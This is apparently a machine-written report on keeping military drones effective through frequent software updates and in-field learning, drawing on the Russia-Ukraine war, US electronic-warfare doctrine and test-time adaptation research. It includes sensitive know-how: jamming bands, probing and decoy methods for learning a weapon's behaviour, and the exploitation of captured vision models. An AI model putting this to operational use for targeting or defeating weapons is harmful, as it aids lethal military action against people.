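# Rapid updating and in-field learning as defences for military drones and AI-enabled weapons

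## What gets updated in a fielded weapon, and how an opponent learns its behaviour

Rapid updating and in-field learning are two ways of keeping a software-driven weapon useful after the other side has studied it. A drone behaves according to its programs and stored data, and an army that works out the pattern can jam the drone, decoy it or avoid it. Developers can respond by releasing a new version, and some want weapons that adjust themselves during use. The war between Russia and Ukraine has made the problem urgent, because both armies fly small drones in huge numbers and have kept changing the radios in them since 2023. However, military engineers usually test one version thoroughly and then leave it unchanged, because the results apply only to the version tested. As a compromise, reviewers can approve a range of changes in advance and let developers make any change within it.

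In this report, a *fielded system* is a weapon, drone or military program that troops already have. The *opponent* is whichever army is trying to defeat that system, so Ukraine is the opponent when the drone is Russian.

### What can change in one drone

The V2U is a Russian attack drone that can search for and choose targets without a pilot. HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, took one apart, and the Ukrainian outlet Espreso reported the findings. The drone carries a Chinese-made Leetop A203 minicomputer with an NVIDIA Jetson processor. It has a single satellite-navigation module, probably because its designers expect Ukrainian jamming, and it appears to navigate by comparing camera footage with stored images of the terrain. A modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator lets a pilot steer it by live video over the phone network. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous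 drone is striking targets in Ukraine* also lists a laser ranging sensor and a radio relay. Russia publishes no version history for the V2U, so the times given below for each kind of change are rough estimates based on comparable systems or reasoning.

Radio settings change fastest. The firmware in a simpler FPV (first-person view) drone, which the pilot steers by its onboard camera, holds a table of frequencies, and a new table can move the control link to another band. In Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025), a member of Ukraine's 13th Khartiia Brigade, call sign Istek, described a Russian drone that his unit could not jam. Its chip supported everything from 300 to 1100 MHz, so a firmware update could shift drones then flying on 700 or 900 MHz anywhere in that range. According to a Euromaidan Press report (2025) on the jammer maker Kvertus, the frequencies in use can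 change within a day.

A drone that navigates by terrain matching needs stored images that match the ground under its planned route, so a crew would presumably load new ones whenever the drone goes somewhere new, and perhaps again after heavy snow. The matching software changes less often, and a mistake in it can cause the loss of the aircraft.

The vision model, which recognises a tank in a camera image, behaves according to its parameters, the numbers (often millions of them) set during training. *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reports that the V2U scans for targets that match pre-loaded images of tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences. This could mean that it stores templates or that it runs a model trained on such images, and developers can replace either. Producing new parameters takes longer than producing a new frequency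 table. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes large networks that needed days of training on massive datasets. Adapting an existing model to a smaller, related dataset takes less time, and training a small detector on current hardware probably takes less again. Developers still have to collect and label footage of whatever the old model missed, which can easily take longer than the training.

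An update can also change the rules that turn a detection into an action, such as how confident the model must be, which vehicle takes priority, and what the drone does when the video link drops. A programmer can edit a threshold in minutes, but the effect may be large. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the Pentagon's policy classes a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Removing the step that waits for the pilot's confirmation would therefore make the drone an autonomous weapon under that policy, even with the same camera and vision model.

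Hardware takes the longest to update. Calibre Defence reports an attack by a V2U with a petrol engine instead of the usual electric one, which changes both the airframe and the supply chain. Replacing the radio link with a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed, is also a hardware change. Older electronic-warfare equipment had to be physically modified for each update, which could take several months.

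Most drones at the front have fewer of these layers than the V2U. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that both armies struggled to bring machine-learning drones to the front in 2024 and early 2025 and focused on fibre-optic models instead. On an ordinary FPV, the radio is most of what can be updated.

### How an opponent learns fixed behaviour

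The cheapest method is to observe many flights. Ukraine's larger radio-surveillance systems, Plastun and Azimuth, analyse Russian emissions over tens of kilometres, and soldiers carry small detectors that warn of individual drones. The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov used data of this kind to give Ukrainska Pravda a breakdown for one stretch of front: 20% of Russian drones between 400 and 490 MHz, 30% between 720 and 1020 MHz, and the rest at 2.1 to 2.3 GHz. A jammer crew can divide its power accordingly. Russia's low-orbit satellites record the positions of Ukrainian jammers, so planners can route drones around them.

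An opponent can prepare in advance for a drone that uses standard radio frequencies. RBC-Ukraine notes that most commercial and mass-produced FPVs send analogue video at 5.8 GHz and take commands at 2.4 GHz or 915 MHz, and trench jammers come tuned to those bands. A Ukrainian officer, in recollections published by Euromaidan Press, said that one of his unit's Mavics (a Chinese commercial quadcopter) lasted six months near Donetsk in late 2022, when there was hardly any jamming. In January 2023 the unit moved to Huliaipole, met Russian jamming, and had three Mavics lost or disabled within two weeks. This is one unit's memory, and the two sectors may have differed in other ways, but it gives an idea of how much jamming can shorten the life of standard drones. When Russian FPVs appeared on 3.3 GHz in 2026, Russia had the advantage for as long as Ukrainian jammers lacked antennas for that band.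 Such a period is the *adaptation time*, the time the opponent needs to find and deploy a counter to a given version.

A captured weapon can reveal what it is able to do, as well as what observers have already seen it do. Istek's team examined the chip for this reason, since knowing its full range let them order jammers for bands that no drone was using yet. HUR's dismantling of the V2U exposed the drone's dependence on a Ukrainian phone network, which observing it in flight would not have made obvious. If the opponent can read the files on a captured drone's storage, it also gets the vision model and can test images on it indefinitely, without any combat.

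An opponent may not need the drone itself to learn its weaknesses. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian engineers building on open-source computer-vision software to save time and money, and anyone can download the same software. Feldman and colleagues argue that adapting a public model to military images alters only a small part of the network, so weaknesses in the original are likely to survive. They based this on laboratory results, years before such drones were common, and did not test any weapon. The worry is still sensible, because a force that relies on one shared model has the same weak points in every drone.

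The third method is probing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), a US military doctrine publication, defines electromagnetic probing as deliberately sending radiation into an adversary's devices to learn their functions and capabilities. A jammed drone may crash, hold its course, turn for home or switch band, and each outcome narrows down how it could be programmed. An opponent can test the vision model with a decoy vehicle, because a drone that dives on the decoy reveals what its model accepts as a tank. Feldman and colleagues compare probing to the opening of a fist fight, when each fighter moves and feints to see how the other reacts. A single trial reveals little, but if the weapon responds the same way every time, an opponent can combine the results of many trials to learn its behaviour.

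An army that probes an opponent's weapon by jamming its link gives away the jammer's position and can no longer listen to that link. Under American doctrine, US forces therefore keep a list of "guarded" frequencies, which are enemy channels they are exploiting for intelligence, and a commander must weigh the gain from jamming one against the intelligence that would be lost.

### A new version, or a weapon that changes itself

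Everything above assumes that a weapon's behaviour stays the same long enough for an opponent to learn it. Two quite different methods can change that behaviour, and four terms distinguish them.

A *baseline* is the exact version of a system that testers evaluated. If they measure how often a drone picks the right vehicle while it runs radio firmware 3, terrain set 12 and vision model 7, that combination is the baseline. Once the drone gets vision model 8, the score applies only to the old version, though it may still be a good estimate of the updated drone's performance.

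A *frozen model* is a trained model whose parameters do not change during use. A V2U fits this description if it strikes using the same target data it was loaded with before takeoff. A frozen system can still respond to its surroundings. Ukrainska Pravda reports that some Russian FPVs change frequency in flight when they meet interference, but if they do so by a rule written beforehand, that rule is fixed and an opponent can learn it.

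*Retraining* means training a new version of a model on newer data, away from the front, and then distributing it. If tank crews start covering their vehicles with a new kind of netting and drones stop recognising them, developers gather footage of netted tanks, add it to the training data, retrain the model, check the result and send out the new version. Every drone that receives it then behaves the same way, and the developer keeps a copy to test.

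In *online learning*, a model changes its own parameters or memory during use, based on what it encounters. Researchers call one family of these methods test-time adaptation. In the same example, the drone itself would adjust to the netting over several flights, without going back to a laboratory. Two drones that left the factory identical could then differ within a week, and the developer would have a copy of neither. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written largely inside the Pentagon's AI office, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) treat both retraining and online learning as ways a system can change after deployment. For both, they ask for monitoring, periodic re-testing and careful version control. Version control is harder with online learning because new versions arise in flight.

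### The older precedent in electronic warfare

Air forces faced a form of this problem long before drones carried vision models. A warplane's radar-warning and jamming equipment relies on a list of known enemy emitters and how to respond to each, which the US Air Force calls a mission data file. A few weapons use such a list to choose targets. The Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone, circles for up to nine hours looking for emissions that match its onboard library of enemy radars, then dives on the source. When the enemy alters a radar, its entry becomes wrong and specialist units have to rewrite it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this reprogramming and divide it into four phases.

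First, analysts collect the new signal and validate it by checking whether the enemy has really changed something or whether a faulty radar or a flaw in the collection has misled them. Next they assess how the change affects friendly equipment and whether to respond. Then they create an update and verify it by simulation, on a bench or on a test range. Finally, units install it. Under the doctrine, units usually change tactics first, for example by staying away from the threat, because software and hardware changes take time. The U.S. Air Force has separate code names for practising the procedure (SERENE BYTE) and for a real update (PACER WARE).

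Updates have become much faster. In 2023 Colonel Joshua Koslov, who then commanded the wing responsible for these files, told reporters that the F-15 and B-52 had received updates quarterly and that his goal was to update the files within three hours of detecting a threat (Breaking Defense, *180 minutes to kill*, 2023). He later told C4ISRNET that more than half of the wing's 70 systems were being updated in three hours or less. Both figures are the commander's own. New equipment takes longer. In 2024 a squadron of the wing needed two weeks just to understand the unfamiliar system on Ukraine's F-16s, which its members considered exceptionally fast (Defense One, 2024). Koslov thought equipment that reprogrammed itself aboard the aircraft, the electronic-warfare counterpart of online learning, was still "pretty far away".

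The *update cycle* runs from noticing a problem in the field to having the fix on fielded systems, and it can be delayed even when the fix is written quickly. At Red Flag, a large US air exercise, a fighter unit met a simulated threat that was missing from its files and "lost" several aircraft. Specialists sent a corrected file before the next mission, but nobody in the unit knew it had arrived, so the jets flew without it and lost again. The day after, they flew with the file loaded and did not lose.

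Forces also try to keep the enemy from learning anything it could add to its files. *Wartime reserve modes* are settings of a radar, radio or weapon that an army does not use in peacetime, because they help only while opposing commanders do not know them. F-35s that flew near Ukraine in early 2022 to map air defences may have encountered one. The US Air Force's Colonel Andrle, quoted in EurAsian Times, described a Russian-made SA-20 missile system that his jet would not identify, although intelligence had already located it. He suggested that it may have been operating in a reserve mode the Americans had not seen before, but the article gives no outside confirmation.

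Small drones are poorly suited to this kind of secrecy. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* puts Russian launches at 10,000 FPVs a day, and some of them land nearly intact on the Ukrainian side. The unused bands on Istek's captured chip were a kind of reserve, but his unit was ordering jammers for them before any Russian pilot had switched to them.

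## The case for frequent updates, as Ukraine practises them

Ukrainian officers who argue for constant updating point to how quickly Russian forces adapt. If Russian forces need only a few weeks to find and deploy a counter, an unchanged drone will stop working within weeks, however well it did in tests. Breaking Defense's *‘They’re also learning’* (2023) reports two officers making this argument at an electronic-warfare conference. Captain Iaroslav Kalinin, a Ukrainian reservist and technology entrepreneur, described the succession of drone types that the two armies had fielded and told the audience, "Whatever I show you becomes obsolete in the next two months." Air Commodore Blythe Crawford, then head of the Royal Air Force's Air & Space Warfare Centre, said that developers releasing version 1.1 had eight weeks to produce version 1.2.

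According to TechRadar's *Ukrainian UAV expert warns US off-the-shelf drones will fail to survive EW*, an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov, which strikes Russian supply routes with modified fixed-wing drones, also said in 2026 that drones bought in a standard configuration soon lose their effect, because the opponent's responses force changes to navigation, radio links and software. Equipment that works one month may need significant changes soon after.

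The American manufacturer Skydio learned this in Ukraine, its staff told CSIS. Its X2 drone followed a US military requirement from the early 2010s, when American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan met little jamming, and its radio used static frequencies. In 2022, Russian jamming broke the drone's links and shortened its range, and the company's reputation among Ukrainian troops suffered. Skydio's teams then visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned in a successor, the X10D, which resists jamming and can navigate without GPS. The case shows that keeping an unchanged design hurt Skydio, but because the company built a new aircraft, it doesn't show how much new software alone could have improved the X2.

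### From combat video back to the developers

For a vision model, the update loop begins with footage. Ukrainian drones stream video into DELTA, the battle-management system that puts reports from drones, satellites and troops on a shared map. In August 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, put the number of streams at more than 100,000 a month. The Azov officer says Russian drivers are already disguising their trucks to defeat AI-assisted recognition. If so, disguised trucks will appear in some of this footage, and an analyst may recognise one because it moves like a truck or stops to unload.

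Someone then has to label it by marking the truck in each frame and recording what it is. CSIS describes how a volunteer team called Avengers, later part of the defence ministry, organised this work. The ministry had too few people, so volunteers and private companies did much of the labelling. To keep their work consistent, Avengers wrote standards that covered image resolution, season and metadata, among other things. Even with these standards, a truck that nobody spots never gets a label, so the best disguises are likely to reach the training data last.

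Next, a developer retrains the model on a selection of frames. A drone manufacturer can request footage that matches its product's flight altitude, camera type and resolution, and train on it inside the ministry's protected environment. Avengers found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single comprehensive one. Small models also fit on the cheap chips in FPVs and are quick to retrain.

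The test that follows is short. Avengers scores each model on a validation dataset that shares no images with the training data. For a particular Russian tank, the validation images include examples in different paint colours, under camouflage, in bushes and beneath anti-drone nets. The score includes false positives, where the model mistakes something else for a tank. Because the test uses only stored images, it cannot measure how the drone will fly when the new model is steering it.

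Updates are easiest to distribute to devices that stay in one place. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon to train its model. The team then upgrades every station with an *over-the-air update*, sent by radio or network instead of by cable or memory card. An attack drone is harder to update because it flies once, and crews may store it in a box until then. Presumably a technician has to load the new model onto each drone in a unit's stock by hand, and any drone the technician misses flies with the old model.

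Finally, the results go back to the developers. Footage from the next flights enters DELTA, and some manufacturers also ask the pilots directly. ZIR System, which makes a target-recognition kit for strike drones, collects reports of the problems new pilots run into and works on them.

### The battlefield-data platform and the AI centre

Vetted developers could already train models on selected Ukrainian footage before 2026. On 12 March that year, the government announced that it was opening the arrangement to foreign partners, according to the Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. The Ministry of Defence's statement, *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*, describes a continuously updated collection of millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Companies can train models on the frames without direct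 access to sensitive databases. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister at the time, said Ukraine had to defeat Russia "in every technological cycle".

By August the ministry was calling the platform Avengers Labs and said it held 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aircraft, including Russia's long-range Shahed drones. Companies with Russian owners, managers or subsidiaries cannot join. Ukraine agreed to share data with Germany in April 2026 and with Britain in August, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*. A month later Britain's defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform.

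Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that British companies cannot download the dataset, and that the ministry anonymises the footage and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. The delay is a reasonable precaution, but it lengthens the update cycle, because a company that relies on the platform cannot train against a new disguise until the ministry releases footage of it.

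The ministry also says that a system trained on this dataset detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. It did not publish the false alarm rate, and a detector can reach a high detection rate by flagging too much. The system analyses video that has reached DELTA, so the 70% figure does not describe a small model running on the chip inside an FPV drone.

On 17 March 2026, five days after opening the data, Fedorov launched Defense AI Center "A1" with British government support. Its tasks include analysing combat data, forecasting Russian actions and developing autonomous systems, according to UNN's *Drones, Middle Strike, Deep Strike and beyond*. He planned similar centres for drones, artillery and longer-range strikes, because in a technological war "the one who goes through the innovation cycle faster wins". LB.ua's *Міністр оборони повідомив про призначення керівників Defense AI Center*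 (2026), on the appointment of the centre's two heads, mentions plans for tools that units can use straight away and for simulated environments to test new software. If the simulations are good, they could catch some of the faults that a test on stored images misses.

Ukraine's defence AI chief has gone further than Fedorov, predicting that the advantage will go to "the system that possesses more data and better understands that data" (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*). This is plausible for recognising vehicles, where more examples usually help, but less obvious for jamming, where one captured radio may be more useful than a million images.

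### Workshops inside the units

Changes to radios, firmware and airframes often happen much closer to the front. *Eyewitness to war* describes Schwennesen's visit in January 2026 to a Ukrainian strike unit's drone workshop. The workshop's engineers and "fighting technicians" are members of the unit. They assemble radios, flight controllers, navigation sensors and fibre-optic spools into complete drones and test them before anyone adds the explosive. They also write custom firmware and work directly with private manufacturers, so a pilot's complaint can reach the part's designer without passing through a ministry.

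A technician showed Schwennesen how small the changes can be. Russian teams reportedly pack explosive into the hollow plastic core of a fibre-optic drone's spool. The Ukrainian engineers thought this wasteful, because the glass fibre wound around the core dampens the fragments, and they were trying to fit electronics there instead.

The workshops can work this fast partly because much of the underlying software is open to anyone. MILELRS and MILBETA, two Ukrainian programs for the radio link and the flight controller respectively, are adapted from civilian projects used by drone hobbyists. They let a pilot see jamming as it happens and change frequency by hand, and can also switch channels automatically. Schwennesen's team found these links remarkably resistant to Russian jamming, although the video feed, which the pilot still needs, remained a weak point.

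Frequent updates depend on authority as well as software. Major General Borys Kremenetskyi, Ukraine's defence attaché in Washington, told the 2023 conference that Ukraine had moved many decisions down to junior officers and sergeants, who do not wait for a general at headquarters. The Azov officer would go further: "Every unit should have their own drone laboratory that can reconfigure those drones." The drawback is that a good fix may stay in the laboratory that made it. A Ukrainian participant in Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study, said that units had to pass on lessons quickly and scale up whatever worked.

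### How long a cycle lasts

Published figures all show that the cycle has shortened, but they measure different things. Open Forum's *Brains v brutality* gives the longest series, which tracks how long a new battlefield technology lasted in service before something replaced it. That was about seven months in 2022, five or six in 2023, three to four in 2024 and four to six weeks by early 2025. The article cites no source for these numbers, and its 2023 figure is more than twice the two months that Kalinin gave that year. Both can be right if a technology survives several versions of its software, but none of these figures comes with a count of actual drones.

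The most recent evidence is Molloy's study of the period from mid-2024 to mid-2026, based on interviews with 38 people, among them Ukrainian soldiers and engineers and Australian defence officials. She puts the cycle for major modifications to long-range drones at four to six weeks, with smaller changes in between, and describes the cycles for FPVs as much shorter. One participant said that changes in the contest over reconnaissance drones came "on a weekly basis", and that within a year of FPV use there had been different circuit boards, new software and a switch to other frequencies. FPV control links mainly used 868 and 915 MHz in 2023 but had spread across roughly 300 to 1,200 MHz by 2025.

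The claim that Ukraine updates its drones "every few weeks" is fair for 2026 if "updates" covers several kinds of change. A unit can switch frequency within days, while a new airframe takes a month or more. These estimates come from people who build and fly drones and believe in changing them quickly. None of the figures shows that a new version regained the effectiveness the old one had lost.

### What the gains from AI guidance rest on

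Advocates most often cite figures from CSIS, which reports that software has extended the range at which drones recognise targets from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. It also reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of attacks that reach their target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%.

Recognising targets from farther away should help because Russian units often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover 200 to 300 metres. If a drone cannot recognise a tank until it is 300 metres away, it reaches the edge of the jamming at about the moment it locks on. If it can recognise the tank at 1 km, the pilot can confirm the target while the video link still works, and the onboard computer can steer the rest of the way without the link.

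The evidence for these gains is weaker than the explanation for them. CSIS based its study on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and it describes no controlled trial behind the percentages. Manufacturers have an interest in high figures. The size of the gain also depends heavily on which pilots are used for comparison. CSIS says autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which is right if pilots without it succeed 20% of the time. Operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots succeed in 30–50% of attacks, and for them success would be about 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely.

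Another Ukrainian manufacturer, who had been testing machine vision for almost two years, was much less positive in May 2025. According to the Institute for the Study of War, he called the technology "raw". He said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres and that drones had trouble following moving ones, although the guidance usually worked on fixed-wing aircraft. Differences in cameras, targets and weather could explain part of the gap between 500 metres and 1 km. Until someone publishes a trial, 1 km is best treated as the range that good equipment can reach.

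The CSIS figures, even if accurate, measure the benefit of adding AI guidance once, not the benefit of updating it every month. CSIS supports updating with an argument rather than figures: both armies keep changing their decoys and camouflage, so engineers have to keep retraining the AI on recent footage to maintain accuracy.

### Too many kinds of drone

An update is only useful on drones that can run it. Molloy counts more than 500 Ukrainian companies making a total of 4.5 million FPVs a year by 2025. Open Forum describes the result as a "zoo of incompatible systems", the downside of a decentralised model that had worked very well in the early years of the war. With so many radios, flight controllers and cameras in use, a fix written for one drone may not work on another. ZIR needs from several weeks to a month to integrate its kit with a new drone design, about as long as some of the estimated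 cycles.

One answer is to put the software in a separate module. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a camera and small computer for about $50 to $100 that fits between the mounting rails of the most common FPVs, and dozens of manufacturers have integrated it. If those drones run the same guidance software, one new version can serve them all. Molloy also finds that the industry is moving from a great variety of designs towards standard, modular ones. But standard modules, like shared vision models, give every drone that uses them the same weak points.

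Official approval can also be slower than engineering. Lyuba Shipovich runs Dignitas Ukraine, a non-profit that supplies technology to the army. She told Open Forum that her team invented a mobile drone-repair workshop in early 2023 and waited nine months for certification, although the team had written the criteria itself.

### Russia's slower cycle and larger volume

Schwennesen reports that captured equipment and intercepted communications suggest a slower Russian innovation cycle, but that Russian forces field a design in large numbers once they have validated it. His workshop hosts said that if a Russian drone did less damage than it could have, the Russians would send ten more. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Open Forum that innovation is not the decisive factor and that "the real competition today is in scaling", a conclusion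 that goes against much of the Ukrainian case.

Fibre-optic drones support his argument, because having the idea early and copying it quickly were not enough for Ukraine to keep up with Russia. Molloy dates the first documented Russian use to 7 March 2024, and Ukrainians had copied the idea a week later. One of her participants said that his company had built such a drone in 2022, but that 500 metres of cable then cost $1,000. Ukraine still had to find a supply of fibre and factories to wind it, and in June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that it was racing to catch up with Russian production.

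The objection applies less to software, because a new frequency table or vision model costs almost nothing to copy. A Ukrainian developer with a working fix can in principle send it to a hundred thousand drones as cheaply as to ten, but in practice the limit is how many drones have compatible electronics. Goncharuk's point about scale is therefore connected to the complaint about incompatible systems. Updating a few thousand drones quickly would matter much less than updating the whole force more slowly.

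Russian commanders also still seem to value speed. Dmitry Rogozin, who heads Russia's Bars-Sarmat brigade, has called for rapid cycles that link front-line needs directly to engineers and factories. Russia has also begun mass-producing Supercam reconnaissance drones with detectors that sense an approaching interceptor and trigger an evasive manoeuvre. Schwennesen expects whichever army shortens its cycle to gain a temporary advantage, and he doubts whether Ukraine can sustain its current pace through years of attrition.

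### Are AI drones in use at scale?

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither army was using drones with AI or machine learning at scale. Ukrainian developers had weak guidance algorithms, little money, too few AI specialists and a shortage of computing power. Russia's Lancet-3 also had problems, and footage from January 2024 shows one locking onto an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

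By June 2026 dozens of AI systems were in use on the front line, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The Dataroom, a separate training platform built with the American company Palantir, concentrates on recognising enemy drones in the air. The ministry says that new interceptors already destroy Shahed-type drones autonomously. In August it described two common ways of using models trained on Avengers data. In one, a pilot picks the target and the drone steers itself through the final stage. In the other, the drone enters an assigned area and finds a target there without a pilot.

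However, the ministry still describes equipping every front-line drone with computer vision and AI as a goal, and it does not say what share have them now. "Dozens of systems" could mean many thousands of drones or only a few hundred. The Institute's 2025 verdict therefore no longer describes what exists, but nobody has shown that AI drones now make up a large part of the total. The case for updating is also better established for radios than for vision models, because troops can see within days that a link no longer works.

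### The Pentagon takes up the argument

On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, that will build and provide autonomous and robotic systems for the whole American military. The United States rarely creates such commands, and the last was Space Command in 2019. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes his justification: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." Fedorov had said nearly the same in March, and the war in Ukraine was the obvious example for both.

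Hegseth emphasised production. He spoke of the cheap computing and commercial manufacturing that have spread low-cost precision weapons, and said that the United States now needs "both quality and quantity". The Azov officer's warning applies to this plan, since a large stock of identical drones would start to become outdated as soon as an opponent began jamming them. To update them as Ukrainian units do, American forces would need engineers and workshops close to the troops, and a way to make changes every few weeks while following US rules on reviewing modified weapons.

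## The case for systems that learn in the field

A unit that updates its drones every week still has to do it on the ground. In flight, an update could only arrive by radio, and a jammer that cuts the drone's link will usually block the update too. The opponent may also change tactics during a sortie. If a jammer crew switches band while the drones are on their way, the frequency table loaded that morning is out of date. Supporters of online learning conclude that the weapon has to work out a response by itself, using its onboard computer and what it encounters in flight.

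The most developed form of this argument concerns radios, radars and jammers. Karen Haigh, who has worked on AI for onboard computers for more than thirty years, wants equipment that can learn from one observation, with little or no connection to other units and little human supervision. In *Cognitive RF Systems*, a lecture to aerospace engineers, Haigh (2026) says surprises are normal in the radio spectrum and warns that "rare modes may be lethal before we have multiple observations". JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), a trade magazine's summary of a podcast, quotes what she expects of a jammer whose signal has failed: "that didn't work – do something else next time". At a conference panel covered in Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial*, she said that an unfamiliar emitter can kill in less than a minute. Even the US Air Force's three-hour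 update would be far too slow to counter such a threat.

The value of learning in flight depends on how fast the opponent changes. Most of the changes Ukrainian officers describe take days or weeks, so a crew can respond to them on the ground. The case for learning in flight is stronger against equipment that adjusts itself, such as a radar that alters its signal as soon as it detects jamming.

### Radios and jammers that learn which signal works

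DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began work on this problem more than a decade ago with two programmes. Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE) targeted radio links, including the mobile phones that insurgents used to set off roadside bombs. At its launch, BLADE aimed to produce jammers that could learn to counter new signals in the field without waiting for laboratory technicians, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA pursues electronic warfare machine learning technology* (2010). Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) followed in 2012 and targeted enemy radars that threaten aircraft.

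If operators can reprogram a radar's signal, that signal may not match anything in a jammer's mission data file. ARC, as DARPA describes it, replaces the file with a loop. The system isolates the unfamiliar signal from the hostile, friendly and neutral signals around it, deduces what threat the radar poses, and transmits a jamming signal designed for a particular effect. It then assesses the result from the radar's visible behaviour and can try something else. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for EW program to counter digitally programmable adaptive radar* (2012) reports that the plan also let human operators command the system and receive feedback from it.

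The fourth step is difficult because the jammer gets no direct confirmation that the jamming worked. According to DARPA's *BLADE* page, the system had to infer this from changes it could observe over the air. For example, if a jammed radio raises its power or moves to another channel, the jamming has probably disrupted it. If the radio falls silent, its user may have lost the link or just finished talking.

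In June 2016 Lockheed Martin (2016), the BLADE contractor, announced that the system had detected, characterised and countered advanced wireless threats during a series of flights, and claimed that it did so "in minutes, not months". The software ran on a Raytheon jammer aboard a modified Piper Navajo, a small propeller aircraft, and worked on signals from military radios, mobile phones and data links, according to ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA, Lockheed Demo Cognitive Electronic Warfare System* (2016). That November BAE Systems, the ARC contractor, received $13.3 million for a third phase, as Defense One's *EW defense moves closer to reality* (2016) reports. BAE's programme manager told Mönch's *DARPA’s Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project* that the second phase had succeeded in a closed-loop test environment and that tests against the most advanced American radars would follow.

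A large neural network cannot learn reliably from one example, so Haigh suggests dividing the work. Engineers train the large network before the mission and freeze it. During the mission, it turns a raw signal into a short list of useful features, and a small final layer turns those features into a decision. Because the final layer has few parameters, the jammer can retrain it quickly during the mission. Engineers can also build in known physics, which leaves less to learn from data.

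### A radio with four channels

The simplest learning radio needs no neural network. Suppose a drone's radio can use four channels, A to D, and sends data in short bursts. After each burst, the receiver reports what share of it arrived, and a missing report counts as zero. The radio keeps a score for each channel and corrects it after every burst on that channel:

new score = old score + 0.5 × (share that arrived − old score)

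The radio normally uses the channel with the highest score. Every tenth burst, it tests one of the other three channels in turn, in case conditions have changed. Engineers call this a *bandit* rule, after one-armed bandit slot machines, because a gambler facing several machines must also choose between playing the best one so far and trying the others.

At first a jammer covers A, where only 10% of the data arrives. Ordinary interference limits B to 20%, while C delivers 90% and D delivers 60%. The scores have settled at these values, so the radio uses C. Then the jammer moves from A to C, so A now delivers 90% and C delivers 10%.

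| Moment | A | B | C | D | Channel in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jammer moves | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | C |
| After one bad burst on C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | D |
| After a test of A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | D |
| After tests of B and C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | D |
| After a second test of A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | A |

The radio leaves the jammed channel after one bad burst, but it needs up to forty bursts to identify A as the new best channel. Without the tests, it would stay on D for the rest of the flight. Before the jammer moved, however, the tests reduced average delivery from 90% to 84%. The correction factor of 0.5 also involves a trade-off. With 0.1, the radio would stay on C for five bad bursts before leaving, but it would no longer leave a good channel because of one unlucky burst.

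A real link is more complicated. Both ends have to change channel together, and Haigh points out that such radios must negotiate how to communicate while they are communicating. She also counts more than 1,000 adjustable settings in one transceiver, far too many to test every combination, so the software has to use the combinations it has measured to estimate how untested ones would perform.

An opponent who captures this radio learns the rule but not the scores, which depend on what the radio has encountered since takeoff. Its next channel is therefore harder to predict than with a fixed hopping pattern, although an opponent who understands the rule may be able to steer the radio by choosing which channels to jam.

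### Adapting a vision model during flight

A radio receives confirmation within a moment of whether its burst arrived, but a vision model that makes errors because of fog, a dirty lens or new camouflage gets no such feedback. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) proposed using the model's own confidence as a substitute, and much of the later work on test-time adaptation builds on it.

A classifier gives each image a probability for every class it knows. *Entropy* measures how widely it spreads those probabilities:

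H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

p(c) is the probability of class c, and the sum is over all classes. Suppose a drone's model gives a vehicle under a net a probability of 0.6 for "truck" and 0.4 for "tank". Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.67. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 it would be 0.33, and with 1 and 0 it would be zero. Tent adjusts the model to lower the entropy. Wang and colleagues expected this to help because, on deliberately degraded photographs, predictions with lower entropy were more often correct.

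Tent leaves most of the network alone. It changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network:

x′ = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

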